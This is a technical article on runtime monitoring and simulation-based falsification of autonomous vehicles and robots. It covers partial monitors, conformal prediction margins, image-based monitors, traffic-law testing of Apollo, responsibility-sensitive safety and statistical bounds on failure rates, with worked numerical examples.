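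"The car eventually arrives" is a co-safety property, the reverse of a safety property. The verdict becomes permanently true when the car arrives. Until then it stays undecided, because a car that has been stuck for a week may still arrive tomorrow.

Suppose a patrol robot must inspect a tank infinitely often, written G F inspect ("always eventually inspect"). No finite trace can show whether the robot satisfies this requirement. The robot may never return after its latest inspection, so the monitor cannot give the verdict true. It cannot give the verdict false either, even after a year without an inspection, because the robot may still resume its rounds and continue them forever.

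Deadlines change what a monitor can decide in all three cases. It can confirm "no collision in the first 60 seconds" after 60 seconds, and it can refute "arrive within an hour" after an hour. It can also refute "inspect the tank at least once every hour", though this is stricter than the original requirement.

### Partial monitoring

Many researchers call a property monitorable only if a final verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. They usually discard other properties, since a monitor could get stuck at "not yet known" and keep running uselessly. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that the discarded properties may still have parts worth checking. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", for when no continuation of the trace can produce a final verdict.

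One example is a simulated rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. It may continue as long as its sensor reports low radiation. If the reading becomes high, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone, and if it becomes medium, the rover must keep inspecting the tanks forever. A monitor for this property starts with the verdict "not yet known". After a high reading, it waits for the move to decontamination, which makes the verdict true. After a medium reading, only the endless patrol is left to check, which it cannot decide during the run, so the monitor stops and frees its memory and computing time. Any other event at the start makes the verdict false.

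To build such a monitor, a program turns the formula into a state machine in the usual way, with a verdict attached to each state. It then checks whether each state marked "not yet known" has a path to a state marked true or false, and changes the mark to "give up" if it has none. This check is fast relative to the size of the machine, but the machine can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

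A partial monitor for "always eventually inspect" alone stops immediately without a verdict. Partial monitoring helps only when a property has other parts that a finite trace can settle. Knowledge about the robot can also help, because it rules out some continuations. For example, if the rover's software never returns to a tank it has skipped, a single skipped inspection shows that the rover will violate "always eventually inspect".

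### When different situations look the same

So far the monitor has received the true distance d. On the road it receives camera images and radar readings, from which it can only estimate d. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) formalize this observability problem in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*. Let σ be the trace of the true state, including the positions of all road users, and let Ω(σ) be the trace that the sensors record. Safety depends on σ, but the monitor has only Ω(σ), and different traces σ can produce the same recording.

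A simple camera system might measure only how wide the vehicle ahead appears. A car 1.4 metres wide at a distance of 4 metres fills the same angle of view as a van 2.1 metres wide at 6 metres. If the required distance is 5 metres, the car is too close and the van is not, but the system records the same measurement for both.

A monitor that never misses a violation may accept a recording x only if every trace σ with Ω(σ) = x is safe, so it must also raise an alarm for the van. If a pale trailer against a bright sky could produce an image of an apparently empty road even once in a million drives, the monitor must raise an alarm whenever it receives that image, even if the road is empty. Nesterini and colleagues expect the exact rule to reject most recordings in practice, which would make the monitor useless. They argue this from the definition and do not measure how many recordings the rule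 would reject.

Nesterini and colleagues propose to balance false alarms (warnings on safe runs) against missed violations (unsafe runs without a warning). Engineers assign a penalty to each kind of error, and a program uses simulated runs to find the formula over sensor data with the lowest total penalty. Suppose that 1,000 runs produce the same recording and 10 of them are unsafe. Raising an alarm on this recording gives 990 false alarms, while staying silent gives 10 missed violations. The alarm is worth raising only if the penalty for a missed violation is more than 99 times the penalty for a false alarm.

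A monitor should also warn early enough for the car to react. The required lead time is the prediction horizon, and Nesterini and colleagues build it in by removing the last part of each recording before checking the formula. This makes the ambiguity worse. If two runs are identical until the last second, when the lead car brakes in only one of them, a monitor that must warn two seconds ahead receives the same data for both.

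### Checking predicted continuations

A monitor can refute "never collide" only when the collision happens, so warning of a collision beforehand requires a prediction. Many self-driving cars and robots already predict several possible futures when they plan their next move. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes two-part rules for such systems. A monitor checks one part on the observed trace and the other on each predicted continuation. A rule might be "if the car ahead has braked hard in the last two seconds, the distance must stay above 10 metres for the next three". When the car ahead has braked hard, the planner discards every candidate move whose predicted continuation breaks the limit.

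The proposal needs fast monitors, because a planner may generate thousands of continuations in each control cycle. The monitoring software that Ulus uses takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. But he reports no experiments on accuracy, and a verdict about a predicted continuation is reliable only if the prediction is accurate.

### A margin for prediction errors

In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) measure how wrong the predictions tend to be and subtract a margin, which they choose using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

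Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 calibration runs that the predictor was not trained on. The program stops each run at the same moment, say after 10 seconds, and predicts the rest. It then subtracts the robustness of the actual run from that of the predicted trace. A result of 0.9 means the prediction was too optimistic by 0.9 metres, and a negative result means it was too pessimistic.

The program then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For n runs and an error rate δ, it takes the error in place

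p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and an error rate of 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.9. If the predicted robustness of a new run is 1.2 after 10 seconds, the monitor subtracts the margin of 0.9 and certifies a robustness of at least 0.3. This is above zero, so it certifies that the run will satisfy the property. With a predicted robustness of 0.7, the lower bound would be −0.2 and the monitor would issue no certificate, although the run might still end well.

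The 5% comes from a counting argument. If the new run and the 99 calibration runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 errors are sorted from smallest to largest (leaving ties aside). It has a 95% chance of being among the first 95, in which case it is at most 0.9. The argument still holds for a bad predictor, but larger errors widen the margin, so the monitor can certify fewer runs.

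| Calibration runs | Error rate | Error used as the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | none, too few runs |
| 19 | 5% | the largest |
| 99 | 5% | the 95th smallest |
| 99 | 1% | the largest |
| 200 | 5% | the 191st smallest |
| 5,680 | 5% | the 5,397th smallest |

Lindemann and colleagues used 5,680 calibration runs for a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The property was that the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The prediction error stayed within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run the monitor certified satisfied the property. For a simulated car in a long left turn, they used 200 calibration runs for each of two steering programs. The error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs for each program, and one certified run strayed too far from the middle of the lane.

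A single margin for the whole formula does not show which part of it is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also describe an indirect method, which puts a margin around the predicted state at each future step and computes the worst robustness possible within these margins. An engineer can then find the step and the predicate that might fail. However, this method makes the monitor more conservative and requires more data. Dividing an error rate of 5% over 200 steps leaves 0.025% for each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The F-16 study had enough runs, but the driving study did not.

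### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee allows errors in 5% of all runs, including those that the monitor does not certify, so the probability that a certified run is safe can be below 95%. Suppose the monitor certifies 200 of 1,000 runs. The guarantee allows about 50 errors among the 1,000, and all 50 could be among the certified runs, in which case a quarter of the certified runs would fail.

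The guarantee also averages over conditions. If a tenth of all runs are on wet roads, a bound that always holds on dry roads and holds half the time on wet ones still holds 95% of the time overall. An engineer who wants 95% on wet roads has to calibrate separately on wet-road runs.

Lindemann and colleagues point out that the average also covers the choice of calibration runs. Some sets of 99 runs happen to contain unusually small errors, which makes the margin too small. If no two errors are equal, about one set in 40 gives a margin that fails in more than 10% of future runs. Larger sets make this less likely.

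Finally, the guarantee applies to one prediction at a moment fixed in advance. A monitor that makes a new prediction every second has a new chance of error each time, so the probability that all its bounds hold throughout a run can be well below 95%.

### When the environment changes

The counting argument fails if the new run comes from a different distribution from the calibration runs. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues demonstrate this with altitude data from a simulated F-16. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration runs and 3.5 feet to the test runs. With the ordinary margin, the bound held in fewer than the intended 80% of runs.

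They use a larger margin to allow for a limited change. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, the program takes the error in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉, counting from the smallest. With 99 runs (n), an error rate of 5% (δ) and a distance of 2% (ε), it takes the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. In the F-16 example, with 2,000 calibration runs and a distance of 14.2%, it takes the 1,885th instead of the 1,601st, and the bound then reached its target of 80%.

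If ε is at least as large as δ, the formula requires an error beyond the largest one, so no number of calibration runs can give a finite margin. A small change in the surroundings can make ε that large. In another simulation, Zhao and colleagues had a robot arm pick up a box and shifted the range of its starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions. The total variation distance between the two sets of starting positions is almost 10%, about twice the limit for an error rate of 5%. The distributions of the prediction errors may differ less, and only that difference has to be bounded.

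Engineers also have to know the bound before the system starts operating. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from runs in the changed environment, but an engineer with many such runs could calibrate on them directly.

### Monitors that work from images

In the examples so far, the monitor had access to the system's state up to the present, and only the future was uncertain. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) instead applies conformal prediction to the observability problem. Its monitor receives only images and checks formulas about the recent past, such as "over the last 1.6 seconds there was always enough space in front", so the only uncertainty is in estimating distances and speeds from the images.

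They also want one monitor to serve for many formulas without retraining. In their main design, a neural network estimates 70 robustness values from the images, covering "always" and "eventually" for seven predicates over five time windows. A program can compute the robustness of any formula that joins these pieces with "and" and "or" by taking minima and maxima of the 70 values. If each estimate minus its margin is no higher than the true value, then any minimum or maximum of these lowered estimates is also no higher than its true counterpart. One calibration can therefore cover all the formulas. Hoxha and colleagues prove that, for computations of this kind, no smaller set of information would be enough for every formula in the family.

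An alternative design, the rolling monitor, estimates only the seven current values and stores them as time passes. This is easier to learn, but the margin has to cover the worst error in the whole window and grows as the window gets longer. In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, the rolling monitor needed a margin of 2.25 for a 16-step window, while the main design needed 0.56.

Hoxha and colleagues offer two guarantees. The weaker one is that the bound holds with 90% probability at a step chosen at random from a run. The stronger one is that, with 90% probability, the bound holds at every step of the run.

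A test on real traffic used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded driving situations, each 8.8 seconds long. It used 50,000 situations to train the network, 1,066 to calibrate it and 567 to test it. The table gives results for the main design, with a margin computed separately for each formula. The letters s, τ and h label three safety-critical predicates.

| Rule | Steps that satisfied it | Steps certified (weaker guarantee) | Violating steps wrongly certified | Steps certified (stronger guarantee) |
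|---|---|---|---|---|
| enough space in front for 1.6 s | 100% | 85.5% | none existed | 40.7% |
| s for 0.4 s | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| τ for 0.4 s | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| s, τ and h for 0.4 s | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The bounds held in at least 90% of cases on every rule, as guaranteed. The monitor still certified almost a third of the steps that violated the rule for s. The guarantee permits this because only 4% of all steps violated the rule, well within the 10% error rate. Mined rules can miss rare failures for the same reason. The rolling monitor was more conservative on this rule and wrongly certified 10.4% of the violating steps.

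Under the stronger guarantee, neither design certified any violating step, but certificates became rare. For τ, the share of certified steps fell from 32.6% to 4.3%, although 62% of steps were safe. For the rule that combines three predicates, the monitor certified almost no steps.

The test also avoided some difficulties of real driving. Hoxha and colleagues drew the images, overhead views of 64 by 64 pixels, from the recorded positions of real road users, so there was no glare, rain or dirt on a lens. The calibration and test situations were random samples from the same part of the dataset, so they plausibly share a distribution. A car that moves to a new city does not have this advantage, and Hoxha and colleagues suggest the larger margins of Zhao and colleagues for such cases.

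### Predicates defined by reference images

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", are easy to see in a picture but hard to write as a threshold on a distance or speed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets engineers define predicates for such conditions with one or more reference images.

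A trained neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar scenes. The predicate is true if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold. Engineers can combine these predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until" as usual.

In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not yet grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives robustness values of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The property "the object is never grasped" has a robustness of −0.018, the lowest of these values, and is violated in the fourth frame, where the gripper holds the object.

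Kapoor and colleagues give a conformal method for choosing the threshold that determines what counts as similar. In each calibration run, a program finds all frames in which the condition is actually true and records the largest distance among them. It then sorts the distances from all runs and picks one as the threshold by the same counting rule as before. With an error rate of 10%, the probability of detecting every true frame in a new run is at least 90%, if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

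There is no matching guarantee that the monitor won't detect the condition where it is absent. These errors cause false alarms when the condition is something to avoid, such as being near an obstacle. They are more serious when the condition is a goal, because the monitor may report that the robot has reached the goal when it has not.

A simulated car that had to reach one corner of a square showed this trade-off. With a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the monitor detected 83% of the frames in which the car was at the goal, and 87% of its detections were right. With the conformal threshold, it detected 93% of those frames, but 79% of its detections were right.

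Kapoor and colleagues also tested their monitor on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. On five multi-phase tasks, it averaged an F1 score of 0.813 (F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and 1 is the best score) and found the right order of phases in four. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. It is a weak baseline, since the version tested was a small one from 2024.

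A further test on DROID shows the method's main weakness. Kapoor and colleagues took 25 recordings of a robot grasping and releasing an object, and used 15 of them for evaluation. The monitor detected every frame after a release, but only 16.2% of its detections were correct. It agreed with the true labels on 16.3% of frames, so it must have reported a release in nearly every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go of it.

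They also report that the monitor identified the order of grasp and release correctly in all these recordings. That result is weak evidence, because a monitor that reports a release in nearly every frame will almost always find one after a grasp. A different network is unlikely to be an easy fix, since the one they used had been trained on DROID itself and separated the scenes better than general-purpose networks did. A formula could instead use the history of the run and count an open gripper as a release only after the robot has held the object. This would require a reliable predicate for holding, but only 72.1% of the holding detections in the same test were correct.

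## Searching simulations for scenarios that break a stated property

A monitor can check only the runs it receives. On the road, those runs depend on traffic and weather, but in a simulator engineers can set these conditions and search for runs that violate a property. Researchers call this search falsification.

A falsification program repeatedly takes a concrete situation from a description that an engineer has written, simulates the tested system in it, and has a monitor compute the robustness of the trace. The program stores each result and uses it to choose the next situation. It stops at the first negative robustness value or keeps collecting violations until its time runs out.

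In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) treat finding a violation as an optimization problem, in which the program looks for the run with the lowest robustness. They add that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether all its runs satisfy the property. A search can therefore find a violation, but in general it can't prove that none exists.

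### Describing the situations in Scenic

The following Scenic program describes a car that follows another. Two lines at the top, left out here, name the simulator and the map.

```
param GAP = VerifaiRange(19, 29)
param BRAKE = VerifaiRange(0.5, 1.0)

behavior CruiseThenBrake():
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=10) for 5 seconds
    while True:
        take SetBrakeAction(globalParameters.BRAKE)

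lead = new Car with behavior CruiseThenBrake()
ego = new Car behind lead by globalParameters.GAP
```

"VerifaiRange" marks a number that the search program VerifAI will choose. VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that Torfah and colleagues describe and also used for the aircraft-taxiing study. The lead car cruises at 10 metres per second for five seconds and then brakes at between half and full force. The car called "ego" starts 19 to 29 metres behind it, and the driving software under test then controls "ego".

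Researchers who test neural networks for images often alter pixels instead, looking for a small change that makes the network misread a picture. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 numbers to vary, while the program above has only two. Torfah and colleagues also want meaningful failures. A pattern of altered pixels may never come out of a real camera, but "a gap of 19.5 metres and full braking" can happen on a road, and an engineer can act on it.

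However, the search finds only failures that the description can express. The program above doesn't vary the rain, so the search can't reveal that rain causes failures. The simulator also has to turn each feature into sensor data, and if it renders rain unrealistically, the system may fail because of the rendering rather than the rain.

### Even sampling and guided search

Suppose both cars drive at 10 metres per second. When the lead car brakes, the tested car reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it travels 20 metres before stopping. The lead car travels 50/b metres, where b is its deceleration in metres per second squared, ranging from 5 at half force to 10 at full force. If the cars start g metres apart, they are closest once both have stopped, at a distance of g + 50/b − 20 metres. If the distance must never fall below 5 metres, the robustness of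 a run is this closest distance minus 5, or g + 50/b − 25.

A simple guided search might start with three random runs and then vary the best one.

| Run | g | b | Robustness | How the program chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 5 | 13 | at random |
| 2 | 23 | 8 | 4.25 | at random |
| 3 | 26 | 10 | 6 | at random |
| 4 | 21 | 8 | 2.25 | run 2 with a smaller gap |
| 5 | 21 | 5 | 6 | run 4 with weaker braking |
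| 6 | 21 | 10 | 1 | run 4 with harder braking |
| 7 | 19.5 | 10 | −0.5 | run 6 with a smaller gap |

Violations make up less than 2% of this space, so independent random draws would need an average of 57 runs to find one.

The alternative is to cover the space evenly. VerifAI offers Halton sampling for this, which places new points in the gaps left by earlier ones. This method ignores the robustness of earlier runs, so it wastes many runs on safe situations, but earlier results also can't steer it away from a violation. A guided search that only moves to lower robustness values can get stuck where every small change raises the robustness, although a violation exists elsewhere. To avoid this, simulated annealing, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues use, sometimes accepts a run with higher robustness.

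Methods of this kind don't help when scenarios close to a failure have the same robustness as scenarios far from it. For example, if a camera loses the lead car only when the sun is at one particular angle, runs at all other angles have the same robustness, so it can't guide the search toward the dangerous angle.

### Mining a rule by trying to break it

Falsification can also improve mined rules. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) observe in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* that the requirements on industrial control systems are often vague, changing or unknown. An engineer supplies a simulation model and a template for the rule. A program fills in the tightest numbers that fit the runs so far, then searches for a run that violates the resulting rule. Such a counterexample need not be a system failure. It shows only that the rule was too tight, so the program adds the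 run to its data and mines again. It stops when the search finds no counterexample.

For the template G (d ≥ c) and the first three runs in the table above, the loop might go like this:

| Round | Tightest rule | Counterexample | Its smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d ≥ 9.25 | g = 21, b = 8 | 7.25 |
| 2 | d ≥ 7.25 | g = 19.5, b = 10 | 4.5 |
| 3 | d ≥ 4.5 | g = 19.1, b = 10 | 4.1 |
| 4 | d ≥ 4.1 | none found | |

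The rule from the first three runs was wrong by more than 5 metres. The distance can fall to 4 metres, so the final rule is still wrong, but only by 10 centimetres. The final rule also helps find design errors, since an engineer who expected a distance of at least 5 metres learns that the car can come closer.

Jin and colleagues tried the method on models of an automatic transmission, an air-fuel ratio controller and a diesel engine, according to *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018). In these closed-loop models, the controller and the machine influence each other, so the mined rule describes how the machine behaves under its controller. A template might read "within τ seconds of a change in demand, the pressure stays within c of its target". The program also checks whether the template is monotonic, which speeds up the search for values such as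 τ and c.

An engine is easier to test in simulation than a car in traffic. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, points out that a few inputs, such as throttle, temperature and pressure, describe an engine's surroundings, whereas almost anything can happen around an automated vehicle. For a car, the search and the mined rule cover only the situations that someone has written into the scenario program.

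Another method treats mining as a single optimization problem. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) compares it with a loop of parameter search and falsification on a transmission model and a detailed engine model. The optimization method returns parameter values for which it has found a violating run, so a result such as "the distance can fall below 4.2 metres" is certain, at least for the model. The loop returns values for which its last search found no violating run, so a result such as "the distance never falls below 4.1 metres" may be false. When there are several parameters, the loop also sets them one at a time, so their order influences which of several equally tight rules it returns.

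### Searching for broken traffic laws

Many test programs for self-driving cars check only whether the car arrives without a collision, so a car that runs every red light on an empty road would pass. To catch such violations, *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic law in a form of STL and searches for scenarios in the LGSVL simulator where Apollo, Baidu's driving software, breaks it.

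They write each law from the driver's point of view, with variables such as "the colour of the traffic light ahead", so that one formula works on every map. Part of their rule for yellow lights says, in simplified notation:

G (yellow ∧ stop line within 3.5 ∧ not yet at the line → F[0,3] speed < 0.5)

In words, a car that has not reached the line must nearly stop within three time steps. The law contains none of these numbers. It only allows vehicles past the line to continue, so Sun and colleagues had to decide what that means for a car just before the line.

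The simulator, LGSVL, was a much bigger obstacle than vagueness in the rules. Of 60 relevant rules, 57 could be written as formulas, but only 24 could be tested. LGSVL had no railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows, for instance, and none of the 12 highway rules could be tested.

A traffic law can usually be broken in several ways. A car can violate "If the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing, the car must stop" by running the light or by failing to stop for the pedestrian. A search that only minimizes robustness might repeatedly find the first kind of violation. LawBreaker splits every formula into such cases and, once it has found an example of one, searches for the rest. Its genetic algorithm changes and recombines the runs that came closest to one of the remaining violations.

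Two versions of Apollo violated 14 of the 24 rules, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents. In one case the car hesitated so long at a yellow light that it crossed on red. In another it drove fast through heavy rain or fog. Some of these runs had no accident, so a test that checks only for collisions would have missed the violations. Apollo 6.0 broke more rules than Apollo 5.0 and had more accidents (96 against 77), which Sun and colleagues attribute to the newer version's learned decision model.

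These results concern Apollo's decision-making, not its perception. Sun and colleagues supplied the true positions of other road users, which the vendor recommended because the perception software was still under development.

They also compared their guided search with random generation, on three traffic situations and both versions. Each method had 420 simulations per attempt and four attempts per comparison. Of 82 possible kinds of violation, the guided search found 23 on average and random generation found 20. The guided search found more in all six comparisons, but in one of them the difference was less than one kind. Random generation is therefore a strong alternative for complicated rules like these, and it has statistical advantages that a guided search lacks.

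### Many rules at once

ScenicRules, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, applies falsification to its whole collection of rules. It contains 200 Scenic programs for ordinary traffic, chosen to represent thousands of combinations of manoeuvres, and 27 for near-accidents. A language model converted summaries of Californian collision reports into the near-accident programs, and people made small corrections.

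Chang and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner and a planner trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 guided runs per program. At about 20 seconds a run, this takes about 38 hours per planner. Between 76.6% and 99.3% of the runs broke at least one rule, depending on the planner and the group of scenarios.

Those shares are a poor measure of safety, since a run counts the same whether the car hits a pedestrian or drifts out of its lane. A second score weights broken rules by priority. A rule's weight starts at 1 and doubles for each rule ranked below it. If four rules have weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, a run that breaks the first and the last scores 9 out of 14, or 0.64. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based planner's average score rose from 0.127 in ordinary traffic to 0.470 in near-accidents. The trained planner's rose only from 0.134 to 0.252, although it broke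 some rule in about 97% of runs in both groups.

The search also found different failures in the same scenario. In one run through an intersection, the tested car failed to yield to an oncoming car turning left, and hit it. In another, it swerved and avoided the collision but left the road. An engineer who fixed only the first failure might well make the car leave the road more often.

### Violations that no driver could have avoided

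A search program that controls the other cars can always make one of them ram the tested car. Such a run violates "never crash" but reveals no fault in the driving software. Fainekos argues that a useful requirement has the form "never crash, unless", and that the difficult part is formalizing the exceptions.

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), proposed by Mobileye, is a set of rules that constrain only a car's own actions. The safe distance to the car in front is the distance the rear car would cover if it accelerated as hard as allowed during its reaction time and then braked at a required minimum rate, minus the distance the front car would cover if it braked as hard as possible. RSS defines a similar safe distance to the side. When both gaps are shorter than their safe distances, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the reaction time and then brake or steer away. A car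 that does this satisfies RSS even if another car hits it.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote RSS in STL and compared it with a plain rule that two cars must never come closer than a fixed distance. They simulated a three-lane highway on which two other cars manoeuvred at random around the tested one. Of 1,000 random runs, 594 broke the plain rule. In 384 of these the tested car had satisfied RSS, so the researchers set those runs aside. Another 19 runs broke RSS without breaking the plain rule. The monitor also detected faults that a person might overlook. In one run, the car accelerated harder than RSS permits just before braking for the vehicle ahead.

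The number of runs the method sets aside depends on the values used in the rules. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assumed a reaction time of half a second, acceleration of up to 4.5 metres per second squared, braking of at least 4 for the rear car and braking of at most 2.5 for the front car. For two cars at 20 metres per second, the standard RSS formula then gives a stopping distance of about 72 metres for the rear car and 80 for the front car, so it requires no gap between them. They warn that their values were for demonstration and may be unrealistic. If the rules assumed that the front car could brake hard, they would require longer gaps and apply in more runs.

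Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on when the run starts. The search ranges allow the tested car to start at 25 metres per second with a stationary car 10 metres ahead. No software could prevent that crash, but a careful driver would not have got into that position. If engineers discard every run in which a crash was unavoidable from the start, they may overlook software that drives the car into such positions.

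Another approach is to accept a scenario only if the program can also find a way for the tested car to avoid a collision. Some earlier tools compute the attack first and then a collision-free path for the car. This check can accept scenarios that the car could not have avoided in practice, because a path calculated with knowledge of the whole run may start to swerve before the attack has begun.

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the specification so that the tested car can't react to an attack before it starts. Each clause of their STL formulas specifies which car's behaviour it may change and which cars' movements it may use. Clauses for the tested car may use the attacker's movements only from the start of the attack. A program first plans the attack against a tested car that doesn't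 react, then fixes the attacker's path and plans the tested car's response. In a typical result, another car cuts in, and the tested car holds its course until the attack is visible, then brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared.

The order matters because a program that plans both paths together may keep the tested car safe by moving the attacker away, and then the scenario no longer tests anything.

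In this method, a language model drafts the formula from a description in words, and a checker returns any violations of these restrictions for repair. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of traffic scenes. Its share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a method with weights hand-tuned for each type of scenario. They judged validity by criteria separate from the formula, including avoidability. Their descriptions led to at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. Learned planners failed more often on the generated scenarios than on the scenes they were made from.

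An escape path shows only that a car capable of these movements could have avoided the crash. The method simulates vehicle paths but not sensors, so a real car might detect the attacker too late to follow the escape path.

Chang and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem. In one scenario, pedestrians caused a violation of the clearance rule by walking up close to the tested car. Most people who judged the scene preferred the car to keep its course, but the default rule ranking favoured an evasive manoeuvre. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause, but their benchmark does not yet do this.

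### Violations that come from the simulator

A simulator and the driving software often run as separate programs that exchange messages. If a message arrives late, the car may brake late even though the software made the right decision. Sun and colleagues say this delay could affect their results.

As precautions, they repeated every violation at least three times, made sure that their computers had enough memory and good connections, and let the monitor read exactly the data that Apollo received. When data arrive late, the monitor and the car both rely on the same outdated information, so the monitor doesn't report a violation based on data that the car didn't have. However, the monitor may also miss a collision that the late data don't show.

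Repetition matters most in a guided search, because false violations can steer the search. If a delay produces a false violation in 1% of runs, 420 runs will contain about four, and the program will treat them as its best results and look for more nearby. Requiring a violation to recur in all of three repetitions would eliminate almost all of these, but it would also eliminate real failures that happen only sometimes. A violation that occurs in half of all attempts would pass that test only one time in eight. Repeating a run ten or twenty times and reporting how often the violation returns is more informative.

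Repeating a simulation cannot expose an error that the simulator makes every time, such as giving tyres too much grip on wet asphalt. Sun and colleagues concede that the simulator may have caused some of the violations they found. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether simulated failures recur on a test track.

### When the search finds no violation

Suppose an engineer draws n independent runs from a scenario program and none violates the property. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

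| Independent runs, no violation | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the failure rate were above 0.15%, the chance of seeing no violations in 2,000 runs would be less than 5%. The same calculation gave 300 runs for the final check of a mined rule. A single violation in the 2,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.24%. Repaired software needs to be tested on new runs, just as a corrected rule does.

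The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the scenario program, because the same software can fail at a different rate in a different mix. With evenly distributed gaps and braking forces, the car in the worked example fails in 1.8% of runs. All its failures require the lead car to brake at more than 8.3 metres per second squared, which happens in a third of runs. If only one lead car in 300 brakes that hard in real traffic, and nothing else changes, the failure rate is about 0.018%. If instead the gap never exceeds 21 metres, the rate is 8.8%.

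A guided search gives no such bound, because each run depends on the earlier ones. In the worked example, the program would soon spend nearly all its runs on small gaps and hard braking. If engineers then improved the brakes and the program found no violation in 2,000 runs, they would have good evidence about those conditions but almost none about the camera that fails at one angle of the sun. Halton points spread over the whole space, but they aren't independent draws either, so the 3/n formula doesn't cover them.

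Fainekos presents an algorithm called Part-X as a remedy. It divides the space of situations into ever smaller regions, uses the runs in each region to estimate how likely a violation is there, and adds up the results. It can report a probability that violations exist even if it has found none. Fainekos contrasts this with random sampling, which would then estimate the failure rate as 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because random sampling gives the 3/n bound as well. Part-X's estimate also depends on how well its statistical model predicts robustness between the simulated points, and a narrow failure like the one with the sun is hard to predict from nearby points.

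Competitions between falsification tools don't show how much to trust a search that finds no violation. In the annual contest that Fainekos describes, every problem contains a violation, and the tools compete only on how fast they find it.

When a guided search does find violations, their number is just as hard to interpret. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their highway experiment three ways, with the same car and ranges.

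| How the program chose the runs | Runs | Broke the plain distance rule | Broke RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 1,000 | 59.4% | 22.9% |
| by searching for violations of the distance rule | 1,000 | 98.0% | 59.4% |
| by searching for violations of RSS | 350 | 85.7% | 16.6% |

Between the first row and the second, the program steered the car into worse situations; the car itself did not become more dangerous. In the third row, the search for RSS violations produced a smaller share of violations than random sampling did. One possible reason is that the RSS formula combines distances, speeds and accelerations, so calculating its robustness means comparing metres with metres per second squared, and the result may be a poor guide for the search. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each quantity by a typical value before comparing them.

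Engineers can still estimate a failure rate while oversampling dangerous situations, if they set the sampling rates in advance. For example, they might simulate hard braking ten times as often as it occurs on the road and count each failure under hard braking as a tenth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, requires knowing how often hard braking occurs on the road, and a simulator cannot provide that frequency.

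## Learning from simulated runs which conditions lead to failure

A search through simulations produces a table of runs, some of which failed. A program can use this table to learn a rule that predicts failure, and a monitor in the vehicle can check the rule during operation. The vehicle doesn't have the simulator's perfect information, so the rule can use only what the sensors record.

### From a table of runs to a rule

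One short run of the car that follows another illustrates the procedure that Torfah and colleagues describe. The simulator records these values once a second:

| Second | True distance (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Rain sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | on |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | on |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | on |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | on |
| 5 | 6 | 13 | on |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | on |

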